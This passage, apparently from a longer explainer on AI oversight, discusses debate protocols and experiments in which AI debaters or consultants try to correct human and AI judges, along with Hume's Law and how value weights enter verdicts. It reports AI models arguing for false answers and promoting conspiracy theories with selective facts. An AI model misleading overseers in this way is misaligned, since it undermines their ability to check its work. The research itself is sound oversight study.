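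The wording of a claim can determine who has to prove what. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, observes that showing something has no effect is intrinsically difficult. One of his examples is a claim that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. A checker who requires proof that the juice is harmless will probably never get it, while one who requires proof of harm may approve something dangerous that nobody has studied well. So two careful checkers could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

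The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A fact-checker could likewise tell the overseer that the levee has a 95 percent chance of holding, and the overseer could weigh that figure against the consequences herself. This is a good rule for oversight because it keeps the checker's opinion of those consequences out of the report.

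Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that to report 95 percent, a scientist has to accept that the evidence supports that figure, so she is still accepting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas later showed how early such decisions can come. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether unclear changes on slides of the animals' livers were tumors. If they counted too many, the government might regulate dioxin more strictly than necessary, and if they counted too few, people might get cancer. An engineer who has to decide whether a dark line in a blurred photograph of the levee is a crack is in the same position, and the overseer may never hear about the photograph.

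Douglas thought that values may help determine how much evidence a scientist requires, but should never take the place of evidence. The engineer may look more carefully for cracks because 700 families live below the levee, but she may not use the fact that repairs would be expensive as a reason to conclude that there are none. Rudner's and Douglas's arguments therefore leave room for fact-checking, but they imply that a checker should disclose close calls as well as her final probability.

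Hammond and two other psychologists later claimed in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* that people confuse facts with values partly because they don't deal with scientific uncertainty explicitly. More recently, Winsberg (2024) called in *Managing Values in Science* for a return to decision theory, which treats how likely something is and how much it matters as separate quantities.

An overseer can also test whether a close call would change the decision. Suppose counting the dark line as a crack lowers the damage the plan would prevent from $90 million to $75 million. In either case, the overseer who values sparing a household at $20,000 approves the plan, and the one who values it at $150,000 rejects it. Only the overseer who values it at $80,000 needs to see the photograph.

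## How well does AI-assisted checking correct overseers who start out wrong?

A corrected flood forecast helps an overseer only if she believes it. If she has lived behind the old levee for thirty years and is sure it will hold, she may reject a sound report that it won't. Several research teams have tested whether AI systems can correct people who start with a mistaken belief. They recorded what judges thought about a claim, showed them AI arguments about it, and asked them again.

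### Disputed claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true or false, and the researchers scored their answers against labels that experts had based on scientific articles.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, using copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o for both, and judges could ask questions over three rounds. Each consultant argued alone for an answer picked at random, so it was wrong about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy:

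| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both among mainstream judges, who already had the right general view, and among skeptics. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptics, though the lead among skeptics was not statistically significant. The lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy misled them more.

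The skeptics also started out almost as accurate as the others. A person can have the right general view and still get a particular claim wrong. For example, someone who believes masks work may be too quick to reject the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

### Supersonic aircraft and black holes

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of 507 human judges on ten scientific topics that most people know little about. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, for instance that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft. They also wrote ten pairs of specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it studied such flights and decided they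 weren't viable, which is easier to believe if you think supersonic aircraft don't exist. About half the participants held the false general belief.

In the basic version of the test, 92 people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among 80 people who talked with a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

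Debate raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount. But because accuracy started below 50 percent, it would also have risen, to about 50 percent, if the debates had only confused people into guessing. The individual changes rule this out, because guessing would have led about 19 of the 38 people who were right at first to switch to the wrong answer, and only 4 did. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer.

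The 45 people with the false general belief improved most, from 20.0 to 44.4 percent correct, but more than half were still wrong after the debate. Their gain was not statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

The figures from both studies make it possible to work out what happened to right and wrong first answers:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19: wrong answers that became right | 45% | 46% |
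| COVID-19: right answers that became wrong | 15% | 31% |
| Science: wrong answers that became right | 35% | 41% |
| Science: right answers that became wrong | 11% | 44% |

So debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did. It came out ahead because it talked fewer people out of right answers.

The averages for consultancy combine very different results for honest and dishonest consultants. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started out wrong ended up right 75 percent of the time if the consultant argued for the truth, but only 19 percent of the time if the consultant defended the judge's mistake. An overseer who is wrong would therefore do best with an honest consultant, but she usually can't tell whether she has one. Debate guarantees that someone will argue for the right answer, but also that someone else will argue against it.

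An overseer's confidence in her mistake also matters. In the COVID-19 debates, judges with little confidence in a wrong answer corrected it 62 percent of the time, while those with strong confidence did so 33 percent of the time. A witch-hunting magistrate would presumably be strongly confident.

### Does a correction carry over to related questions?

Nobody can hold a debate about every answer an AI system gives, so it would help if correcting an overseer on one question improved their judgment on others. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people. For example, someone might read the debate about American policy in the 1970s and then be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. This should be easier for a reader who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed.

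Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the questions before the debate and 58.4 percent on the new ones after it. The second figure was not significantly above chance. Its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme, was reported as 1.0, the highest possible. The researchers had raised their p-values to allow for running many tests, and without that adjustment it would be about 0.14. The result doesn't prove that nothing carried over. The plausible range for accuracy was 49 to 67 percent, so the correction may have carried over very well or hardly at all.

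Carro and colleagues think it did carry over, because people did about as well on the new questions as others did on the debated question. But with so few participants, the true difference could be as large as 15 points. The new questions may also have been easier. A study would need roughly 300 people to reliably detect an accuracy of 58 percent.

### Several judges

The researchers also sorted 216 of their participants into groups of three who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best result for human judges.

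Voting helps only if the individual judges are right more often than not. If three independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority will be right 65 percent of the time, but if each is right only 44 percent of the time, that falls to 41 percent. In groups where most members held the false general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44.4 percent of the time after the debate. Adding judges who share a false belief, such as magistrates who all believe in witches, therefore does little to correct it.

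In one experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI models as judges

Training an AI system can take far more judgments than people have time to make, so developers often use other AI models as judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the ages, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates in which the debaters knew these details, the judges with personas were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the people and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a persona.

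The imitation judges were more accurate than the people they imitated and often answered differently. They agreed with their human counterparts in 66 percent of cases, but judges with these accuracy rates would agree about 61 percent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their success is therefore weak evidence of whether debate would correct a real person with the same beliefs.

Carro and colleagues had a related problem. AI judges already knew most of the scientific answers, so the researchers told some of them to hold the false general belief. Debate then had very different effects on different models:

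| Judge told to hold the false belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may therefore have been role-playing as instructed. The results without assigned beliefs are easier to interpret but were also mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

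The gap in knowledge between debaters and judge may explain some of this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used debates to produce training signals from weak AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That fits the human judges, who knew little about the topics and gained from the debates. It doesn't explain Gemma's decline, unless a model can also be too weak to follow the arguments.

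AI judges that are copies of one model can share the same errors, like checkers who all rely on the same flood map. In three-judge panels of such copies, an outvoted judge gave in during discussion 26 percent of the time when it was right and 18 percent of the time when it was wrong. In panels that mixed different models and personas, outvoted judges gave in 19 percent of the time when right and 26 percent when wrong. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

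### When the AI is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a useful test, but most overseers will expect an AI system to be right far more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with 106 freelance workers. Each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most but not all of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the workers also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

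People with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for people without it. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time, so the participants would have done slightly better by accepting every one. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73 percent.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. Someone who finds that three of the AI's minor claims are correct may trust its conclusion more, even though the mistake is in a fourth. But websites may also be misleading or hard to understand on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers could test whether people who haven't seen GPT-4's answer also become more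 confident in it as they research the same questions.

In a smaller task with 192 people, the researchers had some participants read AI arguments for both answers before talking with the AI system. This didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did when the AI's own answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result is only a promising lead. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, adds that their failure to find an overall benefit is weak evidence about scalable oversight beyond the simple methods they tried.

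### Does AI persuasion favor the truth?

Debate is supposed to work because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Two sets of experiments in 2026 tested whether true claims have an advantage even when nobody argues back.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Each participant then talked with an AI model that argued for or against the theory. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory, which was usually the accurate side. Belief fell by at least 40 points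 for 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory, and rose by at least 40 points for 7 percent of those who heard the case for one.

In another experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points, partly because in 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for a theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An overseer who checked each claim in such an argument separately might find nothing wrong.

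An opponent could supply the missing context. Participants who had heard an AI argue for a theory later had a second conversation, in which an AI model rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But they had also learned that the first AI had misled them, whereas a judge in a debate hears each side accuse the other of misleading her and has to decide which accusation is true.

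In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered questions about physics, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the AI persuaded 76 percent of them when it argued for the true answer and 82 percent when it argued for the false one, a difference that could be due to chance. The students had little confidence on these questions. Across all four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people started out very confident. So an overseer who is sure of a mistake may be hard to persuade, but she seems more likely to be persuaded by an argument for a true answer than by one for a false answer.

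Experience with the AI helped people only if they learned the right answer after each question. With this feedback, they followed a consistently helpful AI 67 percent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. Without it, they followed the helpful AI 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent. Overseers will often lack this feedback, since they need help most with questions whose answers they can't look up.

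### From a corrected fact to a verdict

Apart from some of the conspiracy theories, all these questions have known answers, so the researchers could tell whether a judge had improved. Carro and colleagues left out politically polarized topics to keep to such questions. If a debate changes someone's mind about whether a flood plan is fair, nobody can score the new answer as more accurate. The experiments therefore measure how well AI arguments correct factual beliefs, but don't show what happens to the moral verdicts that depend on those beliefs.

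A year earlier, the same team had tested debate on questions closer to values. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), four AI models debated moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, with another AI model as judge. The researchers first recorded which side each debater favored, then found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended that side. This could help a judge on factual questions if the debaters are well informed, but on moral questions it could pull the judge toward the debaters' values, whether good or bad. The researchers could measure which debater won, but not whether the judge's verdicts improved.

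An experiment could test how correcting a fact changes overseers' verdicts without deciding which verdict is right. In the flood example, researchers would ask each overseer how much damage she thinks the AI system's plan will prevent, how much she values sparing a household, and whether she approves the plan. Two AI systems would then debate only the forecast, and she would answer all three questions again. If she lowers her forecast from $90 million to $75 million, her verdict should change only if she values sparing a household at $50,000 to $100,000. If an overseer whose figure was $20,000 makes the same revision and also turns against the plan, the debate has changed something besides her forecast. Her second answer about the value of sparing a household might show what changed.

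## What is left for oversight when every fact has been checked?

If every debate about the flood plan goes well, the overseer will have the right forecast, count of homes and budget, and she will believe all of them. She will still have to decide whether the city ought to adopt the plan, and more fact-checking won't decide it for her, partly for logical reasons.

### From "is" to "ought"

In 1739 David Hume remarked that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then switch to what ought to be the case. He thought "ought" expressed a new relation, and that these writers should explain how they had deduced it from statements of a different kind. Philosophers now use the name Hume's Law for the principle that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be, which means that it is always possible for the premises to be true and the conclusion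 false.

The logician Arthur Prior argued in 1960 that Hume's Law has counterexamples. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book with the same title, simplifies Prior's case to two arguments:

- Tea is popular in England. Therefore, either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander should be shot.
- Tea is not popular in England. Either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander should be shot. Therefore, every New Zealander should be shot.

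Both conclusions follow from their premises, so Hume's Law seems to fail whether or not the "either/or" sentence is a moral one. If it is, the first argument has a moral conclusion that follows from a fact about tea. If it isn't, the second argument has a moral conclusion that follows from two premises that aren't moral.

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell repaired the law by defining "normative" more carefully. On her definition, a sentence is normative if it could go from true to false when only the standards that determine what ought to be change and every fact about the world stays the same. "The city ought to replace the levee" is therefore normative, while "The levee is forty years old" is not.

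Russell then proved that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless they guarantee that the conclusion is true whatever the standards are. Suppose the premises are true, but the conclusion would be false under some other standards. If we switch to those standards, the premises stay true, because they only describe facts, but the conclusion becomes false, so the premises didn't entail it.

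Prior's "either/or" sentence is normative by this definition, because its truth would depend on the standards if tea were unpopular. The first argument falls under the exception, because if tea is popular, the sentence is true under any standards and so gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone. The second argument uses the sentence as a premise, so its premises aren't purely descriptive.

If nobody ought to do the impossible, as many philosophers think, then facts can rule out some verdicts. A checker who finds that a plan needs $12 million from a $10 million budget has shown that it is false that the city ought to carry it out. But if the city can afford both the AI system's plan and the one with the amounts swapped, different standards can favor different plans, and no list of factual subclaims entails that the city ought to choose the AI system's plan. A checker who certifies only factual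 subclaims therefore can't certify that verdict.

Hume's Law is still controversial. Russell lists about a dozen philosophers who have rejected some form of it, including Philippa Foot and John Searle. Some philosophers think that the non-moral facts fix the moral ones, so that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way. Even if they are right, a checker would still need the principle that connects those facts to the right verdict, and Pigden points out that such a principle, even if true, is not a truth of logic.

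A moral realist can accept Russell's theorem, because it doesn't imply Ayer's view that moral claims are neither true nor false. The same method proves that premises about the past don't entail conclusions about the future (with a similar exception), and Pigden notes that nobody infers from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false.

This comparison also shows a limit of the theorem. Storm records can be very good evidence for a flood forecast without entailing it, and perhaps some facts are evidence for a value premise in a similar way. But the next storm will test the forecast, while two people who disagree about a value premise may not agree on any test.

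### A fact-check that moves the threshold

Numbers make it easier to see what fact-checking leaves undecided. Say that an AI system has compared two rules for people who live beside the river. Rule A makes everyone in the flood zone move out, and rule B lets them stay once the city has warned them. The system scores each rule from 0 to 1:

| | Safety | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
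| Rule B | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Let *w* be the weight an overseer gives to safety, and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to freedom. The totals are:

Rule A: 0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*

Rule B: 0.5*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) = 0.7 − 0.2*w*

Rule A wins only if 0.7*w* is more than 0.4, which means that *w* has to be above about 0.57.

A fact-checker discovers that many of the people who move out will move to cheap houses farther down the same river. Rule A's safety score falls to 0.6 and its total to 0.3 + 0.3*w*, so it now wins only if *w* is above 0.8. As with the flood forecast, the correction changes the verdict only for overseers whose weights lie between the old threshold, 0.57, and the new one, 0.8. It gives no evidence about how much weight safety deserves.

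Sometimes a correction makes the exact weight irrelevant. If rule A's safety score is *s*, the threshold is 0.4 / (*s* − 0.1). When *s* falls to 0.5, the threshold reaches 1, and rule B is just as safe as rule A and leaves people freer. Anyone who cares about freedom at all then has a reason to choose rule B. The Denver police and their critics could agree on a new bullet for much the same reason. The verdict still depends on the value premise that only safety and freedom matter here, but many more people will accept that premise than will accept any particular weight.

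The scores may contain value judgments too, as the definition of flood damage did. A checker can't verify a freedom score of 0.3 until someone has decided how much worse it is to lose a family home than to lose permission to build a garage.

### The judge at the end of each argument

Researchers who prove theorems about debate have to represent human judgment somehow. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) represented it as an oracle, which in computer science is a black box that answers a question in a single step. Their example was an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. Every passage has to be correct, and they took correctness to be "defined by human judgement," but no expert has time to read every contract the system writes in training.

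Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated checking a contract as a long computation, some of whose steps consult an oracle that stands for human judgment. In this type of debate protocol, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also studies, one AI system makes a claim about each step. If the other system objects to a claim, the debate stops and the verifier settles only that claim, with the oracle's help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgments needed stays the same however long the computation is, so a rater might need to see only a few sentences of the contract.

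But the guarantee depends on the oracle. A successful debate reaches the answer that a very long series of human judgments would have reached, whether or not those judgments were good. Suppose the oracle is the witch-hunting magistrate, and the outcome of a debate depends on whether he thinks a heretic deserves to hang. He says yes, so the debater who predicted this wins and the one who argued for mercy loses. This result is consistent with the theorem, and a more efficient protocol would reproduce the magistrate's values with less work.

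Later work has improved the protocols without removing this dependence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a protocol that is simpler than its predecessor and has stronger guarantees. It also proves that the protocol is optimal, in a technical sense, unless researchers assume more about the structure of the human judgments. Further gains may therefore depend on what researchers can learn about the judges.

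Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allowed for a human checker who makes mistakes. One of their examples is a conference schedule. If the schedule breaks at least one of 50 requirements, an organizer who checks one at random has at least a 2 percent chance of catching the problem. With enough checks, she can limit the risk of accepting a bad schedule.

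The method covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and it needs checks with a known chance of exposing a false statement. Nobody has such a check for "Safety deserves a weight of 0.7." A realist may think this statement is true or false, but she would still have to explain what the organizer should sample to check it.

### Tolerating a small share of wrong answers

If the oracle is sometimes wrong, a protocol could try to work around its errors. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed such a protocol in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumed that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

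In his protocol, one debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human answers to any set of questions with anything he likes, as long as the set is no more than a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds despite any errors within that limit.

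Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's whole case depends on one human answer, Bob replaces it and wins. If she has eleven separate arguments that share no questions, he can spoil only ten of them.

This could protect people from a narrow prejudice. If the magistrate judges well except when heretics are involved, and heretics come up in five of the 1,000 questions, Bob can replace all five answers. Alice then can't use them to get anyone hanged.

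A bad weight for safety is a harder problem. It might distort the answers to hundreds of questions, which would make the protocol's assumption false. Or it might come up in just one question, on which every argument for rule A depends. Bob would replace the answer to that question, and Alice would lose. She would lose for the same reason if she argued for rule B, so the city would get no verdict.

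Irving also pointed out that the error rate depends on which questions people face. A judge may be wrong about fewer than 1 percent of the questions she meets in ordinary life, but debaters trained to win may steer toward strange questions that she gets wrong most of the time. Bob's set of questions is also too large to write down. Irving suggested asking a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, whether to reject each answer as it comes up, and testing Cliff on sample questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't know how to avoid this.

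Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety and philosophy, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving had wanted an assumption that experiments could verify. But an experimenter can't count the wrong answers without knowing the right ones, and many of the questions people would put to the oracle have no independent source of right answers. Dai also suspected that the rule made Bob too strong. The answers relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob might be able to replace them all.

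Irving replied only to the question about ε, and suggested two approaches. Sometimes people can get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a larger team with more expertise and more time. Comparing these with the usual answers would help estimate the error rate, provided the researchers knew how often each kind of question comes up, which he admitted is hard. Failing that, developers could use an option Irving conceded "isn't amazing", which is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little.

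His first answer works well for factual questions. Engineers with a month to study the levee will probably judge it better than an overseer with an hour. The answer is much weaker for questions of value, because the careful team may share the overseer's mistake. A panel of witch-hunting magistrates could spend a month on the heresy questions and confirm every quick answer, and the measured error rate would be zero. The result could also depend on who is on the panel, since moral philosophers still disagree after studying such questions for far longer than a month.

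The other answer is to set ε low enough to keep the system useful, without measuring how often people are wrong. People might be wrong about 10 percent of the questions, while the system stops being useful when ε goes above 2 percent. Developers who then set ε just below 2 percent would have a working system without a guarantee.

### Is ethics a separate problem?

Dai and Irving had a related discussion about a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of a safety case for an AI system trained by debate. The sketch assumes "good human input," meaning that the judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Random errors should average out during training, but systematic errors would not.

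Dai worried that debaters would confront people with questions unlike any they had considered. People can handle such questions by philosophical reasoning, but that is slow. They also accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, so what they conclude may depend on which arguments they hear first.

Irving was more optimistic. He compared imperfect philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works well within limits that physicists understand. Even if people never learn the better theory, debaters might convince them that a question falls outside the limits of the old one. The system would then decline to answer it. Irving accepted that this would leave people unable to use some of the knowledge in their AI systems.

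Dai doubted that anyone knows the limits of our philosophical theories that well. People can see that a theory gives wrong answers to some questions without being able to say exactly where it can be trusted. Dai thought an AI system that had to use Newtonian physics for every physics question would be a disaster, especially if it had adversaries.

Another participant thought the two were mixing up questions whose true answers take a lot of work to find with questions that have no true answer, where people can only deliberate and decide what they want. This participant put ethics in the second group. People might still waste most of the value of the future by deliberating badly, but on this view that danger has nothing to do with getting debate to work.

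This describes the theorems correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proofs hold whatever the oracle's values are, so mathematicians can improve debate without settling any moral question. But the argument assumes that moral realism is false. If there are moral truths, the magistrate's answer about heretics is wrong, and it is one of the systematic errors that Irving's protocol is meant to handle.

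Debates may also change the values they depend on. In the Hong Kong experiment, a few minutes with a chatbot seemed to shift people's moral ratings for two weeks. A judge who hears hundreds of AI arguments about safety and freedom could come to weigh safety differently, even if every factual claim was true. Developers who let AI systems argue about values in front of a judge have therefore chosen a method of moral deliberation, even if they didn't mean to.

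### Three ways to handle an open value premise

An overseer who can check only facts has at least three options once the facts are in. She can make the verdict conditional on the weights, take the weights from a body with the authority to set them, or decline to certify a verdict. Here is what she might report about the river, using the corrected scores:

| Approach | Report |
|---|---|
| Conditional verdict | Rule A if safety's weight is above 0.8, and rule B if it is below |
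| Authorized weights | Rule A, because the council's average weight for safety is 0.85 |
| No verdict | The scores are correct |

A conditional verdict keeps the most information, and a checker can certify it because the threshold of 0.8 follows from the scores by arithmetic. However, somebody still has to supply a weight before the city can act or a developer can reward the AI system for recommending one of the rules. The number of conditions also grows quickly, and few readers will work through the 1,024 possible combinations of answers to ten separate yes-or-no questions of value.

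Conditional verdicts are also open to abuse. An official who wants rule A and reads that the threshold is 0.8 can claim that she has always given safety a weight of 0.85. Asking her for the weight before she sees the threshold would make this harder, though she might still guess whether a higher or lower weight favors rule A.

Taking the weights from a city council produces a usable verdict and makes someone answerable for it, since residents who dislike the weights can vote for a different council. But the council's values may be bad. A church council in Peter the Venerable's time, for example, might have given the welfare of Jews a weight close to zero. A council's weights can also rest on factual mistakes, as when members care so much about safety because they greatly overestimate how many people drown.

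The members may also disagree, and the result can then depend on how their views are combined. Suppose two of five members care only about safety, so they give it a weight of 1, and the other three give it a weight of 0.75. The average is 0.85, which favors rule A, but if the members vote instead, rule B wins by three to two. They can't determine which method is fairer by learning more facts about the river.

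Declining to give a verdict is the most cautious approach and the closest to UK AISI's safety case. The institute limited its sketch of that case to questions about AI research and excluded those that involve value judgments. It also describes a debate protocol that returns no answer when small changes in the judges' probabilities could change the result. This makes the protocol safer but useless for questions where that happens.

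Keeping values out is harder than this suggests. In the sketch, one copy of the AI system helps developers prioritize research directions, and which research should come first depends partly on what matters most. A city that gets no verdict still has to choose, because doing nothing keeps the old rule in force, even for people who would be better off under another. An AI system that has to act will also act on some set of priorities, even if no overseer has approved them.

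Whichever approach an overseer takes, readers may trust the result too much. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which explanations from language models made people faster at fact-checking but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. Participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues describe a "dependency trap," in which people most want help from AI where human judgment is unreliable, but need that judgment to know whether they can keep relying on the AI.

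These studies were about factual answers, so they don't show how strongly people would react to a checked argument with an unchecked value premise. Still, if a checker has certified 19 of a plan's 20 subclaims, a busy official may consider the plan 95 percent verified, even though the last one could reverse the verdict. She may also forget the "if" in a conditional verdict, or assume the checker found the council's weight to be true. Even a report with no verdict could look like approval if it lists many check marks under the AI system's recommendation. A checker can reduce these risks by stating the weight in the same sentence as the verdict and by putting the check mark next to the 0.8, not rule A.
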